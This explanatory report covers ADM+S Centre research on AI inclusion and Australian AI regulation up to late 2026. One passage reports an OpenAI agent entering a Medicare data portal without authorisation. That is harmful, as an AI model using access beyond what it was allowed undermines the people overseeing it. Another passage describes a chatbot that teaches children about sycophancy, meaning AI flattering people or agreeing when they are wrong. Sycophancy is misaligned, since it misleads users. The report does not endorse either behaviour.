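Thomas's work on generative AI has moved from counting users towards working out what people need in order to use it well. He co-leads a project on this with Anthony McCosker and Kath Albury of Swinburne University of Technology, and Burgess is one of its investigators. The ADM+S Centre's *Critical Capabilities for Inclusive AI* page describes the project's main facility, the Inclusive AI Capabilities Lab, as a place where researchers, partner organisations and members of the public can try out and evaluate new tools. The partners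 include the ABC, the Australian Red Cross and Telstra. Researchers could, for example, watch whether a charity's clients notice when a chatbot gives them wrong advice about a payment, which a survey question about "recent use" would not reveal.

A related project aims to measure these abilities. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Critical AI Capabilities Index (CAIC Index)*, it will cover people's knowledge, competence, confidence and discernment, as well as outside conditions such as cost, safeguards and chances to learn. Thomas is an investigator and Telstra is again the partner. If it works, the index should help distinguish people who have chosen not to use AI from those who lack the means or the skill. But if it relies on people to rate their own judgement, it will have the same problem as Digital Ability, because those who are worst at spotting a chatbot's mistakes may be quite sure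 that they can spot them.

McCosker and two Swinburne colleagues are also evaluating ten community AI Hubs, which teach AI skills to people at high risk of digital exclusion, including older people and people with disabilities. The ADM+S Centre's *Community Learning for Inclusive AI* lists neither director among the researchers.

Burgess's QUT GenAI Lab helped to develop a voice chatbot that teaches children about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong. The lab worked on it with the centre and another ARC centre, which studies children and digital technology. Children can switch between a mode that always agrees and one that responds more carefully. If a child proposed hiding a parent's slippers, for example, the chatbot would endorse the plan in the first mode but might ask how the parent would feel in the second.

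The chatbot grew out of a pilot study by Henry Fraser, Burgess and seven others. Hearing both answers makes the problem easy for a child to grasp. The problem is also somewhat urgent. An Australian government survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 found that 78% had used an AI chatbot, and that 54% of those had done so for personal or social reasons. However, a child who can spot flattery in a mode labelled "always agree" may not recognise it in an ordinary chatbot without that label.

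### The community panel

In October 2026 the centre published the findings of a community panel that its Swinburne researchers had run with Telstra. Dominique Carlon, who also works with Thomas on the two capability projects, led the panel. Its 25 members, aged 19 to 68, took part in workshops and gave written responses. Nickels (2026), in *Knowing when and when not to use AI*, described them as coming from "diverse backgrounds and life circumstances", which suggests they were chosen for variety rather than at random.

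Members told the researchers that AI was becoming hard to avoid, and two-thirds felt pressure to use it or to avoid it. They considered critical thinking more important than knowing how the systems work. Most distinguished between asking a chatbot to explain something and relying on it for personal advice, and only some were comfortable asking about health or money. Over half thought AI made information easier to find, but most no longer trusted themselves to tell whether an image, video or recording was real. Members wanted more public say over AI and more accountability from governments and companies.

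Some of this fits with other research at the centre. In an eye-tracking study, the doctoral student Sara Allawati found that people gave Google's AI-written summaries twice as much attention as the ordinary links but were unsure how far to trust the summaries. Nickels (2026), in *New research reveals Australians' concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI*, reported similar unease about authenticity when the media use artificial voices.

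The percentages deserve little weight. Even if the 25 people had been a random sample, the margin of error on "two-thirds" would be about 19 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from just under half to about 85%. Selection bias could distort the results more. Almost all members were interested in attending public events about AI, but people who agree to join AI workshops are probably keener on such events than their neighbours. Nobody was over 68, so the sample left out the age group with the highest rate of digital exclusion.

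A small panel is better suited to finding out how people think about a subject and what a larger survey should ask. The most useful idea here is that deciding not to use AI can be a skill, which the researchers call "AI discernment". This complicates the assumption that low use means people are missing out. The planned capabilities index is also meant to measure discernment, so it is hard to tell how much of the idea came from the panel and how much from the people running it.

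The panel's findings will feed into a new national study of the abilities people need in everyday life with AI. That study will be more convincing if it includes people in their seventies and eighties as well as people who would never sign up for an AI workshop.

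## What the centre's leaders have said about regulating AI

Thomas and Burgess contributed to two long submissions on AI regulation, in August 2023 and May 2024. Kimberlee Weatherall led both submissions, and she and other colleagues have since made most of the centre's public arguments on the subject. The Australian government proposed broad rules for high-risk AI in 2024 and dropped them in 2025. In November 2026 it promised stricter but much narrower rules for the companies that build the most capable models.

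### Rules that apply before anyone is harmed

In 2023 the government was considering a risk-based approach, in which a company's duties grow with the harm its system could do. A company that makes a spam filter might have almost no duties, while one that makes a program to help diagnose cancer would have many. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) gave this approach "qualified support" in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*.

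They supported it mainly because it can prevent harm. Lawsuits come after the damage, but a duty to look for risks during design may stop a bad system from reaching anyone, and a duty to keep monitoring can catch problems that appear later. In May 2024 Weatherall and colleagues added that individual lawsuits are not enough because AI can cause harm at a speed and scale not previously possible.

The researchers' qualification was that a law telling companies to reduce risks must be enforceable, with some kind of "or what?" Otherwise a company could write a careful assessment of the bad financial advice its chatbot might give, file it and change nothing. They wanted the government to fix gaps in the underlying law, because some harms from AI had no legal remedy in Australia, unlike in similar countries. Regulators were also overworked and short of resources, and the researchers suggested giving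 unions and advocacy groups more ways to enforce the law. In the 2024 submission they pointed to a gap in consumer guarantees, which seemed likely to cover a company that sells an AI app but not the company that built the model inside it.

They also asked who would decide how risky a system is. The developer or the organisation using it usually knows most about it, but both have reasons to understate the danger. Possible remedies include publishing some risk assessments, or putting each type of system in a default category and making the company prove that its system belongs in a lower one. The researchers doubted that "reversible" harms were necessarily less serious. An agency can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but the person may have lost their home in the meantime.

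Both submissions note that contributors may not agree with every point. Weatherall had 27 contributing authors on the 2023 submission and 15 on the 2024 one. Thomas and Burgess helped produce the case for early, enforceable duties, but neither document identifies which parts they wrote or whether they had reservations.

### The mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. They would have applied to organisations that develop or use AI, and included risk management, testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. The government offered three ways to make them law: adding the guardrails to existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to adapt those laws together, or passing a separate AI Act.

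According to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), centre researchers Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson sat on the government's AI Expert Group, which led the proposal's development. Weatherall said she was "really pleased" to see the proposal out for discussion.

Thirteen other researchers wrote the centre's formal response that October. Neither the directors nor Weatherall are listed as authors, in Weatherall's case perhaps because she had worked on the proposal. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) chose the AI Act in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. They thought the guardrails would not solve every problem but were an important step the government could take immediately. They also thought public agencies could face stricter rules than businesses, without a delayed start, and some heavily regulated industries might be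 exempt.

The researchers wanted Parliament to put the basic duties in the Act and leave the details to binding instruments that are easier to change but Parliament can still reject. This would let the government classify a newly dangerous use of AI as high-risk without passing another law. But a later minister could remove that classification almost as easily, and businesses would know less about what might count as high-risk in a few years. They also proposed a central AI body, possibly temporary, to keep the rules current and impose them across the public sector.

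### The National AI Plan

The government abandoned the guardrails in December 2025, when it released its *National AI Plan*. It would rely mainly on existing laws and add targeted ones where needed. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators.

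The government dropped the guardrails "with almost no explanation", according to Henry Fraser of QUT, who traces the change to May 2025, when Tim Ayres replaced Husic. Fraser wrote that two and a half years of consultation and expert advice had gone into the guardrails, and that the consultation had found existing laws inadequate. The government also spent 15 months and A$200,000 convening a new expert advisory body, then scrapped it in February 2026.

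Jake Goldenfein, Christine Parker and Weatherall responded to the plan on 2 December with an article asking who would benefit from it. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) focused on the law in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*. They wrote that it can be hard to establish who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, because these systems are complex and partly autonomous. Courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law, and governments had issued at least 21 separate policies on their own use of AI.

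Weatherall welcomed the AI Safety Institute but questioned its budget of about A$30 million over four years. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) compares this with about A$460 million for the UK's institute. The gap is smaller in the other comparisons, with Australia budgeting a little over A$7 million a year, Canada A$10 million and Singapore A$11 million. Weatherall also cited OpenAI's US$19 billion research budget, but testing a model costs far less than building one.

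### Are existing laws enough?

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails in August 2025. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), it preferred existing laws that apply to any technology and feared that special rules for AI would discourage innovation. Stephen King of the commission later argued in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (2026) that AI is not a single issue, because data centres, model training and everyday use each raise different problems, which also vary between industries. If so, one set of rules for the whole economy could be clumsy.

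The centre's researchers accept part of this. In 2023 they wrote that regulation should generally target activities, decisions and outcomes rather than a particular technology. They disagree with the commission about whether laws that mostly apply after someone has been harmed are enough.

The shortage of test cases could mean that AI rarely breaks the law, or that the people affected cannot discover what happened or afford to sue. There is better evidence that rules without much enforcement achieve little. In October 2025 José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, Alexandra Sinclair and Weatherall looked for AI transparency statements from 224 government agencies, and easily found only 29. A deeper search produced links to 101. Statements that are hard to find do little for transparency, though some agencies may have been exempt from publishing one.

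The commission's concern about cost is still reasonable. A bank can test a system much more thoroughly than a café owner who buys a rostering app, and the European Union is struggling to implement its rules for high-risk AI. Angus and colleagues' plan to adapt the guardrails to different sectors would have partly helped, but they would still have had to decide how much to expect of small businesses.

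Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, made a different argument for the government's approach. In a speech that Bello y Villarino and Fraser quoted, he called "regulatory certainty" an important insurance policy. This is hard to reconcile with the government's actions, because businesses had to prepare for mandatory guardrails in 2024, a mostly voluntary approach in 2025 and new mandatory standards in 2026. Even an imperfect AI Act would probably have been more predictable.

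### The Medicare breach and the new regulator

The government had begun to turn back towards regulation before the public learned of the breach. On 15 July 2026 Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, promised mandatory national standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his own department. The standards, as described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, would include rules on how large data centres get power and use water. Albanese also promised to protect artists' work from unauthorised AI training, and he planned to introduce legislation early in 2027.

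In September OpenAI told the government that one of its agents had entered a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June without authorisation. The portal publishes statistics, and the information the agent took has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

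Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote to Albanese in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies and early access to new models for security agencies. The committee has members from both major parties, and its co-chair, Jonno Duniam, is a senator from the opposition Liberal Party, so support for stricter oversight extended beyond the government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

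On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and legislated standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to do the following, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026):

- let independent experts evaluate their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

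The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and the regulator could impose large penalties, though the government has not said how large. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider changing the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described a possible new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

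These rules fit the breach fairly well. Security controls during development might have stopped the agent, and a strict notification deadline would have spared the government a three-month wait. The 2024 guardrails might not have helped, since it is unclear whether they would have covered a model still in training overseas. In their May 2024 submission, however, Weatherall and colleagues, including Thomas and Burgess, had warned that more autonomous systems would be harder to control and that the largest models had surprised even experts.

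The new regulator would also partly answer the "or what?" question, because it would have penalties to back up the duties. But Angus and colleagues wanted a central body that would keep rules for high-risk AI in general up to date and impose them on government agencies, while the new regulator would deal with a handful of companies. The institute may also need far more money to evaluate all of those companies' models.

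### One hiring tool under three policies

A hiring tool shows how much the scope of regulation has shrunk. An employer might buy a program that ranks job applicants and gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history. The program doesn't collect applicants' sex, but it ranks many women lower because they took time off to raise children. The employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and nobody tells the others why they weren't chosen.

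| Policy | Who would have duties | Checks before use | What a rejected applicant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 guardrails | The tool's developer and the employer | Risk management and testing, if the tool counted as high-risk | Challenge the decision |
| 2025 plan | Whoever existing laws already cover | No general duty to test AI | Complain under existing laws, such as discrimination law |
| November 2026 announcement | A frontier AI company, if the tool uses its model | Evaluation of the underlying model | Nothing new |

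In 2024 the government had not settled its definition of high-risk AI, but it would probably have covered a tool that can stop people getting a job. The developer might have found the problem in testing by comparing the scores of men and women with similar qualifications. Checking only whether the tool picked the same people as previous managers could have missed the problem, particularly if those managers also marked applicants down for career gaps.

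Under the 2025 plan, the ranking might still be unlawful, but a rejected applicant would first have to suspect the tool and then find evidence. The privacy-policy disclosures required from December 2026 will help a little because, as the law firm Gadens explained, employers must make them too. The applicant could then learn that a program was involved, though not necessarily that it penalised career gaps. The plan also raised the possibility of further workplace rules. The Lowy Institute noted that the government wanted to review how algorithmic decisions affect labour rights, rostering and surveillance.

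The November 2026 standards would probably not address the problem at all. They do not apply if the tool is an ordinary scoring program. If it runs on a frontier model, the model's maker would have to address serious risks and security, but an evaluator could approve the model without seeing this employer's ranking. The standards could still accompany other reforms, such as tougher privacy law, but on their own they leave out most of the automated decisions the centre studies.

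### The digital duty of care

The government has also been working on a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This is closer to the centre's usual subjects. The government announced the policy in November 2024, after Delia Rickard's independent review of the Online Safety Act, but did not respond to the review in full until April 2026, according to UTS (2026). The Australian Government's May issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), proposed that the duty cover social media, messaging, games, dating services and general websites. In July, ministers said it would also make AI companies responsible for designing safer products.

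Researchers from the centre and the University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics published a policy brief on the proposal in June. They wanted platforms to deal with discrimination, exclusion and poor access to information as well as dangers such as online abuse. ADM+S's *Digital duty of care for online safety and platform accountability in Australia* (2026) describes two possible designs. A risk-based law would make platforms assess and reduce the harm their services could cause. An outcomes-based law would go further and make them create a safe, inclusive environment. The second would be harder to enforce, because a court can more easily decide whether a company ignored a known danger than whether its website is inclusive enough.

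Their main practical request was a national platform observatory to track what algorithms show Australians. Platforms often publish only totals, such as the number of posts they removed, which would not show whether a service kept recommending gambling videos to teenagers. In July, Nicholas Carah, Weatherall and Daniel Angus (2026) similarly argued that the duty's success would depend on its scope and on people outside the companies being able to observe and challenge what platforms do. They are right that a regulator needs independent evidence. The centre also has an interest, because its researchers already build tools for this kind of monitoring and could expect to play a part in a new observatory.

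The government announced its Digital Duty of Care bill in September 2026. The bill would let people opt out of social media algorithms, according to RMIT's *Expert available to comment on Digital Duty of Care bill*. That would give users some control over their feeds but would not by itself give researchers the data they asked for.

### What Thomas and Burgess have said since 2024

Neither director seems to have publicly taken a personal position on the National AI Plan, the digital duty of care or the new AI regulator. Thomas did sign the centre's early 2025 submission on automated decisions in federal agencies. In November 2025 he co-wrote the "AI divide" article, which is about who uses AI rather than what the law should require of AI companies.

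There is even less from Burgess on regulation. The ADM+S Centre lists dozens of articles that its researchers wrote for The Conversation, a news and commentary site, from October 2025 to September 2026. Thomas appears on the list once, for the AI divide article, and Burgess does not appear. Angus, Weatherall, Fraser and Parker wrote much of the commentary on regulation. The list does not cover interviews or talks, and it ends before the government announced the new regulator.

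Public comment on the duty of care has also come from their colleagues. The centre's announcement of the policy brief names neither director, and neither sat on its 2026 symposium panel about the duty. RMIT offered journalists Caitlin McGrane, who works in the same school as Thomas, as its expert on the bill. APO lists ten authors for an earlier centre submission to Parliament's social media inquiry, and neither director is among them.

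None of this shows that Thomas or Burgess disagrees with the centre's lawyers. Burgess's work on the Australian Ad Observatory provides a practical model for the proposed platform observatory, but she does not appear to have said whether she supports the proposal.
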